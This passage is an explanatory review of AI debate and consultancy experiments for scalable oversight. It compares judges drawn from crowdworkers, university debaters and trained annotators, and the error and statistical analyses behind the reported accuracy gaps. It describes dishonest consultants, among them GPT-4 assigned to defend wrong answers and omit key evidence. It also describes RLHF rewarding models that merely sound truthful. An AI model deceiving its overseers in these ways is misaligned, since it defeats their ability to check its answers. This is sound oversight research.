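# How the choice of judges changed results in AI debate and consultancy experiments

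## Debate, consultancy and the people who judge them

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a true answer from an adviser who knows more than the person asking and may not be honest. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. AI safety researchers test both procedures with people or language models in each role and measure how often the judge is right. The judges have included crowdworkers, university debaters, paid annotators and language models, so the reported accuracy depends on who judged as well as on the procedure.

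The experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. Developers train today's assistants largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This method depends on people noticing errors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that annotators who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

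Researchers can't tell whether a judge answered a question correctly if nobody can check the answer. They therefore usually pick questions with known answers, give the evidence to only one party, and see how well the other party does. The uninformed party stands in for a future human supervisor, and the informed party stands in for a system that knows more than any supervisor.

### The 2018 proposal

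*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues considered it an empirical question whether this holds in any particular setting.

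"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Because each debater looks for the weakest spot in the other's case, the debate narrows to one point small enough for the judge to settle without surveying every fact about both places.

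The theoretical argument for debate draws on an analogy from computer science. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that it can do only a modest amount of work. Working alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If one adviser gives it a purported proof to check, it can answer those in NP. If two advisers with unlimited computing power debate before it for many rounds and both play perfectly, it can answer every question in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger, and it includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The consultant in later experiments is roughly like the single adviser in the NP case, except that the consultant's evidence rarely amounts to a proof.

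Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to choose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This doesn't show how people perform as judges, which they left to later work.

### One question under both protocols

Michael and colleagues printed transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question, with people in every role. They picked this pair because the two sessions had different outcomes, so it shows how the two methods work but isn't evidence about average results. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science-fiction story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted scapegoats for a scheme of his own. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.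 The judge has not read the story and starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

In the debate, each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, highlighted on the judge's screen as genuine. Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents, under arrest with a cache of arms, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked B to quote the sale scene in full.

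In the second round, A quoted a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, while B stayed with Cold War politics. The judge moved to 60% for A and again demanded the sale scene. A then quoted a passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. B didn't have room to quote the whole sale scene but included the part where Pashkov pockets that invoice. The judge finished at 99% for A, reasoning that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested any of it.

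In the consultancy, the consultant drew answer B, the wrong one, and had twice the space per turn, so each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. In the opening speech, the consultant explained Pashkov's mission to change places with an American colonel, quoted a line about Cuban agents buying arms, and promised to bring up the remark about disturbances near the United States. The consultant left out the arrests and the planted invoice, and nobody else in the session had read the story. The judge stayed at 50%, told the consultant to continue, and did not reach the correct answer in the end.

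Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities so that they could reward judges for honest doubt. A judge's score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction for length, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1, one who ends at 99% on the right answer scores about −0.01, and one who ends at 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Under this rule a judge does best, on average, by reporting exactly what he or she believes. The stated probabilities also let researchers measure calibration, meaning how well a judge's confidence matches how often that judge is right.

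Chance decides which answer the consultant defends, with even odds. One reason is fairness to the comparison. In a debate each answer has one advocate, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that someone defends it, and a 50/50 consultant is equally uninformative. A judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%. Accuracy in consultancy is therefore the average of two quite different rates:

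$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy with a truthful consultant} + \text{accuracy with a deceptive one}).$$

To take invented figures, a judge who accepts 90% of truthful consultants and sees through 50% of deceptive ones scores 70%.

The other reason is the link to RLHF, where a single model also tries to please a human who cannot check its work. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a deliberately dishonest worst case of that arrangement. An ordinary assistant would presumably be right more than half the time, and for this reason Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used large language models in all the roles. If debate beats consultancy, that shows an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time, but not how much an opponent would help when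 the adviser is mostly truthful.

### Hiding the text

Most of these studies take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Crowdworkers read a long text and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some after 45 seconds with the text. The hard subset consists of questions that fewer than half of the 45-second readers got right. From this subset, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and they cut the four options to the right answer and the wrong one that readers had marked as most tempting. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

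In the hidden-text design, the debaters or the consultant can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and quotations. The stories are old science fiction. They averaged around 28,000 characters in Michael and colleagues' sample, and judges of the human debates in that study saw about 3.5% of the text. Judges therefore rely heavily on quotations. Khan and colleagues had software compare every quotation with the story and mark it as verified or unverified. They acknowledged that without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a plot to fit the wrong answer and the judge couldn't detect it. Irving and colleagues had made the same point about a coin flip, arguing that debating heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

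Hiding a story is an artificial way to make a judge ignorant, and Khan and colleagues tried other setups first. In one, GPT-4 was both debater and judge on questions from general-knowledge and reasoning tests, with the same information in both roles. In another, a weaker model judged stronger debaters. Debate helped the GPT-4 judge on only one of ten tests and did not help the weaker judge. A judge with the same information as the debaters can answer from its own knowledge and disregard the debate, and the models often conceded when told to defend a false answer. These findings come from models up to GPT-4-Turbo. Kenton and colleagues objected that hiding the text imitates only one part of the gap between people and a system that surpasses them, because such a system will also reason better and know more. Since schooling does not help judges with a story they have not read, experiments on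 QuALITY can also reveal little about the effect of differences in subject knowledge.

Judges' accuracy can be compared with an unaided baseline, the score of judges who see the question and the two answers but no arguments. Khan and colleagues measured this baseline at 60% for people and 48% for language models, where guessing would give 50%. The human score suggests that the wording of the answers hints at which one is correct, but it is imprecise because it rests on 480 judgements on only 24 questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges gave each answer an initial probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they seldom felt they knew the answer at the start.

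The upper reference point is the accuracy of people who can read the whole text, which Pang and colleagues found to be 89% on the hard subset when readers had unlimited time. A judge who sees only excerpts should not expect to do better than someone who reads everything. For the later experiments, 89% is a slightly low ceiling because they dropped the questions that unhurried readers had disagreed about. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate whether each official answer was correct, and used the doubtful cases to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues treated 89% as a lower bound for human readers of their own questions.

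The distance between the two points gives a scale. Khan and colleagues used a measure called performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under the protocol} - \text{unaided baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{unaided baseline}}.$$

With a baseline of 60% and a ceiling of 89%, a judge who scores 80% has recovered 20 of the 29 available points, or about 69%. The same score would be a poorer result for judges who already scored 75% on their own.

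### Two meanings of "expert"

The word "expert" can be confusing in this literature because it has several meanings. The "unreliable experts" in the title of the paper by Michael and colleagues are the people who argue, and they are experts only because they have read the story. Khan and colleagues use the word for any party with access to the text. Their "expert judge" may read the whole story, which gives an upper limit for judges' performance. In ordinary English, an expert judge would know the field, as a chemist would when judging a debate about chemistry. A study of "non-experts overseeing experts" may involve nobody with relevant professional knowledge. "Debater" and "consultant" are clearer names for those who argue, and "judge with subject knowledge" is clearer for someone like the chemist.

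Judges' skill at arguing is a separate factor. Of the 19 people who debated and judged for Michael and colleagues, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. None of them had access to the story when judging, but many knew very well how people behave when defending a weak case.

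### How groups of judges differ

Judges differ in at least six ways that could change a result. They give different amounts of time and care to a transcript, depending partly on pay and incentives. Some have more experience with arguments than others. Some researchers screen their judges, train them or give them feedback, while others take whoever signs up. Judges also differ in subject knowledge, although less so when the questions are about a story they can't see. Their prior opinions vary too. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began with no strong view on any question, and that they had not tested debate on people with firm convictions. The judge may also be a language model, which researchers use because it is cheaper and faster than a person.

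These traits often occur together. The New York University judges had practice in debating, earned an hourly wage, learned the correct answer after every session and competed on a leaderboard. If such a group outperforms anonymous crowdworkers, the comparison doesn't show which of those advantages were responsible. "Judge skill" therefore means how often a judge is right under a given protocol, whatever the cause.

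### Accuracy and ranking

Changing the judges can raise or lower accuracy in both debate and consultancy, and it can also change which protocol has the higher accuracy. The protocol gap is debate accuracy minus consultancy accuracy, in percentage points. The protocol ranking is the sign of that gap. The table shows invented scores for three groups of judges.

| Group | Consultancy | Debate | Protocol gap |
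|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| B | 75% | 85% | +10 |
| C | 82% | 80% | −2 |

Group B scores higher than group A by the same amount under debate and consultancy, perhaps because its judges read more carefully. A researcher who tested either group would recommend debate. Group C also scores higher than A under both protocols, but it does better with consultancy than with debate, so a researcher who tested only C would recommend consultancy. The judges in C may be good at cross-examining a single consultant, while a second adviser mostly gives them more to misread.

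The gap between debate and consultancy can also shrink without changing sign, and this is almost unavoidable as judges' accuracy in consultancy nears the ceiling. If readers with the full text reach 89%, judges who already score 85% in consultancy can gain only about four points from debate. A small gap among strong judges may therefore mean that they had little room to improve.

Chance is the other complication. If each group in the table made 100 independent judgements under each protocol, the standard error of group C's gap would be about 5.5 points, so a gap of −2 would be compatible with a true advantage for debate of several points. Even the 12-point difference between A's gap and C's gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. Real samples are often about this size. Michael and colleagues, for example, collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies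 between people. Showing that a ranking has flipped takes far more data than showing that one group is more accurate than another.

Comparisons across studies are harder still, because the judges are never the only thing that changes. Early studies with crowdworkers found no benefit from debate on QuALITY questions, while the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, with experienced debaters, found one. But the crowdworkers could look at the story for 90 seconds, and the later judges could not see it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three explanations that Michael and colleagues offered for the different results: longer debates, a wider gap in information, and judges who could ask questions. None concerns who the judges were. Michael and colleagues also said their accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones.

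The debaters also changed, from people in the 2023 study to language models in Khan and colleagues' study. The questions differed too, because Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong answer, while the other two teams used the most tempting one. A random wrong answer is likely to be easier to reject.

The cleanest way to compare two groups of judges is to give them identical transcripts. Khan and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts that their human judges had also read. This works only if the transcripts are finished before judging begins. When judges can question the debaters, as in the Pashkov debate, their questions affect which evidence the debaters present, so two groups of judges who start from the same story will read different debates.

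## Crowdworkers and experienced debaters on the same reading questions

In 2022 and 2023, overlapping teams centred on New York University ran three experiments in which people argued over QuALITY questions before human judges. Online workers judged the first two, and the arguments did not help them. Most judges in the third were university debaters, and debate beat consultancy by about ten percentage points. The teams also changed much else between experiments, including what they compared debate with, so the results do not show that debate only works with good judges.

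### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest form of debate, in which neither side replies to the other. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and defended assigned answers, right or wrong, in arguments of at most 500 characters, each supported by one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

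The judges were 194 anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To apply, a worker needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating. Of the 400 applicants who then took a short reading test, 249 scored above the 90% threshold. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or about $16.40 an hour for someone who is right 65% of the time. They learned immediately whether they were right. About one task in ten was a disguised attention check, and the researchers barred anyone who scored below 60% on these. Only 6.2% of workers lost access this way, which suggests that most judges were not careless.

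Workers acting as judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button that opened the full story and started a 90-second timer, after which they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and in a third they saw the snippets and the arguments as well as the story. Workers rotated through these conditions but never saw the same question twice.

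Parrish and colleagues broke down accuracy by how they had chosen each question's wrong answer. They chose wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers, or that people who had read the whole story considered the most tempting. For about half the questions, the wrong answer met both criteria.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
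|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by about four to ten points in each row, and adding arguments lowered it by one to five points. The researchers concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. Their judges benefited from being shown the relevant passages but not from having them explained.

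Part of the reason may be that many judges didn't use the explanations. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Lack of time is a less convincing reason, because the median judge who was shown arguments answered in 57 seconds, and in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the longer limits barely helped judges who had arguments to read.

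Parrish and colleagues warned that their result might apply only to this set-up. They suspected that debate works because debaters can rebut each other, which their writers could not do.

### Rebuttals and permission to abstain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added the rebuttals, hiring new writers to answer the existing arguments. They also recruited judges more selectively. On Upwork, a freelance platform, 144 people applied. Applicants wrote a paragraph on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about a favourite fruit. The researchers rated 56 applicants as strong and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot round, they kept the more accurate half, which left 16 judges for the main experiment.

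These judges had five minutes with the story for each judgement. Michael and colleagues later described both 2022 studies as giving judges 90 seconds, but only the one-turn study did. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they also answered questions with the story and snippets but no arguments.

The experiment also introduced the option to abstain, which judges chose by setting a seven-point answer slider to its middle position. At first, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if it was right and cost 60 cents if it was wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents, so a judge did best to abstain unless at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. The researchers then changed the payments so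 that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 75% sure, and reassured judges that they would not lose the job for abstaining often.

The table gives the judgements made after the rebuttals. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out abstentions.

| Payment scheme | Judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
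| Original | Story, snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Abstention encouraged | Story and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Abstention encouraged | Story, snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Judges who saw arguments were about three percentage points less accurate than those who did not under the original payments, and arguments made no difference under the new ones. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Rebuttals also had little effect. Under the original payments, judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after them. Under the new payments, their accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but it rose almost as much for judges who saw no arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%.

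Changing the payments had a clearer effect. Among judges who saw arguments, abstentions tripled and wrong answers fell from about 21% to 13%. Right answers also fell, so the judges had become more cautious but not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain the null result. The researchers reread four stories with all the arguments and rebuttals written about them, and gave the arguments and rebuttals average marks above 7 out of 10. They judged that 90% of the rebuttals for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, responded directly to the opposing argument. However, they noticed that some questions asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these were somewhat defensible.

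Neither 2022 study included consultancy, so neither measured the difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy. Both tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and some well-chosen snippets.

### Debaters judging debaters

Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and had 413 sessions by August. Their 19 participants, most of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Judges were paid the same hourly wage whatever their score, so their motivation had to come from the leaderboard and their own pride. Participants met regularly to review incorrect judgements. They collected advice for questioning a consultant, such as asking for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had avoided, or proposing a version of events that would support the other answer and seeing how the consultant responded.

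The same people also judged sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, did the arguing.

| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

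When people did the arguing, debate led to more accurate answers, better-calibrated judges and shorter sessions than consultancy. Judges in debates were still overconfident when they felt most certain. When they were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right only 88% of the time.

Human debate was also the only setting in which judges beat the −1 they would have scored for answering 50% and stopping immediately. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 elsewhere. They were right at least 74% of the time in every setting, but outside human debate, the penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes outweighed the gains from correct answers.

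Consultancy between people did badly because judges believed the consultant 40% of the time when the consultant was defending the wrong answer. If there were equal numbers of honest and dishonest sessions, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right in about 88% of the honest ones. Dishonest consultants couldn't reach 50% by refusing to answer questions and forcing the judge to guess, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending and would take silence as a sign that it is wrong.

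### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reread every session between people that had ended in a wrong judgement and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. They published the results as percentages, which are consistent with 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies. The last two columns below show how common each error was across all sessions, including the ones that judges got right, calculated from those counts.

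| Error | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | All debates | All consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 6% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Judge stopped just after changing sides | 8% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
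| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 14% |
| Honest side made poor use of its evidence | 46% | 20% | 7% | 5% |

The first two columns suggest that debate has more room than consultancy to improve through better judging, as Michael and colleagues concluded. A third of the debates that judges got wrong ended too soon, either after a single round or immediately after the judge had switched sides. A rule requiring one more round would have given the debaters a chance to correct the judge. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater also overlooked useful evidence that a better debater might have found.

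The last two columns suggest a different explanation for the accuracy gap between the protocols, which is that consultancy judges sometimes never saw the relevant evidence. This happened in 13 of the 96 consultancies (14%), which is more than the whole difference in accuracy. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. Judges missed clear arguments and followed false intuitions about equally often under both protocols. These errors make up a larger share of the wrong debates mainly because debates had fewer errors of other kinds.

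These counts are small, and the people who labelled the errors had also designed the experiment. Still, the counts suggest that debate's advantage came mostly from the second adviser and little from any special ability of these judges to follow a debate.

### The size of the gap

The ten-point difference is less precise than it looks. With 130 correct judgements out of 154 debates and 71 out of 96 consultancies, the gap is 10.5 points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

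$$0.105 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{154} + \frac{0.740 \times 0.260}{96}} = 0.105 \pm 0.105.$$

The true gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy could be anywhere from about 0 to 21 points. Michael and colleagues reported p = 0.04, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one they observed would turn up about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. If one of the 25 mistaken consultancy judgements had been correct, the same test would have given p = 0.07, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. An experiment would need roughly 250 sessions under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap at these accuracies.

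In November 2023, habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, linked to the study on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research. One commenter there called it a negative result presented as a positive one. The commenter pointed to the wide error bars and said the researchers had reported only one significant difference in accuracy across all comparisons between the four settings, with a p-value close to the significance threshold. The commenter also suspected that academics would have called debate promising whatever they found.

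The charge of bias is hard to support because Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar had both co-authored a paper with "Debate Doesn't Help" in its title. One of the researchers replied that he considered the result positive and would have said if he thought otherwise.

The statistical complaint is stronger. Four settings allow six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for testing all six would require a p-value below about 0.008. The correction is arguably too strict, because the experiment mainly compared human debate with human consultancy. But even without it, the data are compatible with almost no advantage for debate.

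Michael and colleagues had checked a different weakness themselves. The ordinary test treats every session as independent, although the same judges appeared many times and the mix of judges changed over the months. They therefore fitted a model in which the chance of a correct judgement depends on the setting $s$ and the judge $j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + u_{sj}).$$

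Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $\beta_s$ is the effect of the setting, $u_j$ is the judge's general skill, and $u_{sj}$ is that judge's additional strength or weakness in the setting. Human debate was the reference setting, with $\beta_0 = 1.8$, and human consultancy had an effect of −0.7. For a typical judge, this gives probabilities of about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy. The difference remained barely significant (p = 0.0487).

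The model accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to get more of the debates, but not for who was arguing or for practice. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June, after participants had spent months on debates. They noted that when regular feedback meetings began, people were experienced with debate but still learning how to judge consultancies. Some of the gap may come from this extra experience with debate. However, everyone may also have become a better judge by the summer, which would have favoured consultancy.

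### Whether better judges explain the difference

The 2022 and 2023 results may be compatible, so they don't show that debate succeeded in 2023 because the judges were skilled. The two experiments compared debate with different baselines. The crowdworkers in 2022 could already search the story, and adding arguments didn't help them. In 2023, debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser lied half the time to a judge who couldn't check the story. The crowdworkers might also have done better in debate than in consultancy, but no one tested this. The university judges might have done just as well with snippets for both answers and no arguments, a condition that Michael and colleagues did not include. No experiment has shown that the ranking of protocols differs between these two groups of judges.

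The university judges were probably better at weighing arguments, but the groups never took a shared test that could show it. Their 84% accuracy looks higher than the 68–72% of the Mechanical Turk workers with arguments, and only slightly higher than the 78–83% of the Upwork judges when they chose to answer. But the figures are not comparable, as Michael and colleagues warned, partly because they hid the text and kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Recruitment doesn't show that the crowdworkers were worse judges either, since the Mechanical Turk workers had passed a reading test, the Upwork judges had been selected for their accuracy at this task, and both groups earned more when they were right.

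The two 2022 studies also offer a rough test of whether better judges make debate more useful. For the second study, the researchers replaced screened crowdworkers with a small group of proven judges, gave them more than three times as long, and added rebuttals. All three changes should have favoured debate, yet the arguments still didn't help. Better judges, at least of this kind, were not enough when they could still read the story themselves.

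For judges' skill to explain the gap between debate and consultancy, it would also have to help more in debate, and the error counts show little evidence that it did. Better judging could even narrow the gap. Michael and colleagues describe a consultancy in which a judge's careful questions drew the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and participants collected advice meant to make this happen more often. The university judges differed noticeably in skill, but the overall averages of 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy cannot show whether the best judges gained the most from debate.

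### Length, questions and the hidden story

The three causes that Michael and colleagues proposed have not held up equally well since 2023. They expected length to matter because a debater who may always face another round has less reason to lie. But simply adding rounds seems to do little. Adding rebuttals did not help in 2022, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a language-model judge was equally accurate after one round and after two.

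A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one language model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it before a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first response.

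All of these debates had a fixed number of rounds, though, so they don't test what happens when the judge can extend the debate until satisfied, which was the feature Michael and colleagues had in mind. Their own debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, but the debaters didn't know which round would be the last.

Pilot sessions that Michael and colleagues ran in autumn 2022, before the main experiment, give some support for letting judges ask questions. When judges had to stay silent, debaters repeated the same points, judges stayed confused about basic facts, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they thought their case was already obvious. The researchers gave no accuracy figures for these sessions. Later work with model judges suggests that interaction is not essential. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when the judge could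 ask questions between rounds. In the self-play experiment, debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points on both easier and harder questions, without any questions from the judge. Human judges may make better use of questions than models do.

Access to the story is the most plausible of the three explanations. A judge with the text open can look for the answer directly, and at least a fifth of the surveyed crowdworkers did so instead of reading the arguments. A judge who can't see the text has to rely on the arguments. Snippets were useful in the one-turn study, which fits this account because it suggests that readers lacked the right passage. In the 2023 debates, judges saw passages chosen by both sides. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, 402 characters against 362, so the quantity of evidence can't explain debate's advantage. A dishonest consultant could leave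 out the passage that mattered, but in a debate the opponent could quote it.

Debate can also help when no information is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues let their judges see both the problem and the proposed answer, and debate still improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken.

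The pattern suggests a reason why access to the story mattered so much in 2022. Judges could easily open the text, so the writers' advantage over them may have been too small for the arguments to add anything. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and programming problems differ from stories because judges who see the whole problem may still not find the answer.

### The same judges with GPT-4 arguing

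Of these experiments, the GPT-4 sessions come closest to holding the judges fixed. The judges came from the same pool, worked under the same rules and had the same kind of questions, but debate went from leading consultancy by ten points to trailing it by two. If the change is real, switching the debaters can be enough to reverse which method does better.

The data don't show that debate has any advantage when GPT-4 argues, since the interval around the gap runs from about −15 to +10 points. The gap is about 13 points larger with human debaters, but the interval around that difference runs from −4 to +29, so debate may have the same advantage whoever argues.

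However, the debaters probably affected the results too. In debates, GPT-4 quoted 127 characters per round, about a third as much as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated something already on the page, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated its engagement with the opposing argument 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for humans. A judge gains little from hearing a second debater like this.

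GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Participants found that asking for a summary of the whole story, or asking about the other answer, often exposed the deception. A judge who caught GPT-4 deceiving them knew that its assigned answer was wrong, but when it defended the right answer, judges could never be quite sure that it wasn't hiding something. Michael and colleagues suggested that training to be helpful and honest had made GPT-4 worse at deceiving than a more capable system would be, and acknowledged that better prompts might have improved its performance.

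"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" concludes that more skilled advisers make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. Judges' average accuracy was higher with human advisers than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% against 80%), but neither difference is significant. Comparing people with one model also can't separate skill from other differences between them, such as GPT-4's tendency to repeat its quotations.

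Later summaries tend to leave out this half of the experiment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues for the finding that judges are less accurate in consultancy than in debate. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, this was true only when people were arguing. But the GPT-4 result comes from one model and one set of prompts, and Khan and colleagues later found an advantage for debate when language models argued before hired annotators.

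## Screened and trained annotators judging language models

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models argue about QuALITY stories, with hired annotators as judges. The researchers trained and tested the annotators, who were neither anonymous crowdworkers nor university debaters, and dropped almost a third of them before running any trials. In the main experiment, the annotators were right in about 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The judges at New York University had shown a gap of the same size between debate and consultancy when people argued, but no gap when GPT-4 did.

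### Recruitment and training

Pareto, a platform that finds annotators through referrals, supplied 30 workers. It used referrals and its own vetting to select people who were fluent in English and good at general reasoning. They earned a flat $35 an hour, including for training, regardless of whether their judgments were correct. That is about twice what a typical Mechanical Turk judge made in 2022.

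During a week of training, each worker answered 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the magazine *Slate*, while the later experiments used hard questions about science fiction. Khan and colleagues kept the two sets apart because they wanted a method that carries over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without them. Anyone supervising a very capable system would also have known answers only for the easier questions.

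Teaching the workers to state their confidence was harder. At first they saw a running score based on a quadratic rule, which penalises a judge by the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. Like the scoring rule at New York University, it rewards honest reporting, but many workers thought they should always claim maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score, explained what good calibration means, and had everyone who passed the later screening play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus for an hour or two.

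### Choosing judges without an answer key

In the next week, the 30 workers each judged 24 hard questions about science fiction without learning the answers. Khan and colleagues then measured how often each worker agreed with the consensus and rated the quality of their written explanations high, medium or low. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations were rated low, which left 21. The bottom quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so only one or two of the nine removed workers can have been dropped for their explanations alone.

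The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them to keep only the workers who scored best on hard questions, because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has an answer key. If they had selected judges that way, the results would have overstated what a supervisor without the answers could achieve.

Agreement can substitute for accuracy if the consensus is usually right. Suppose a worker is right with probability $p$, the consensus is right with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

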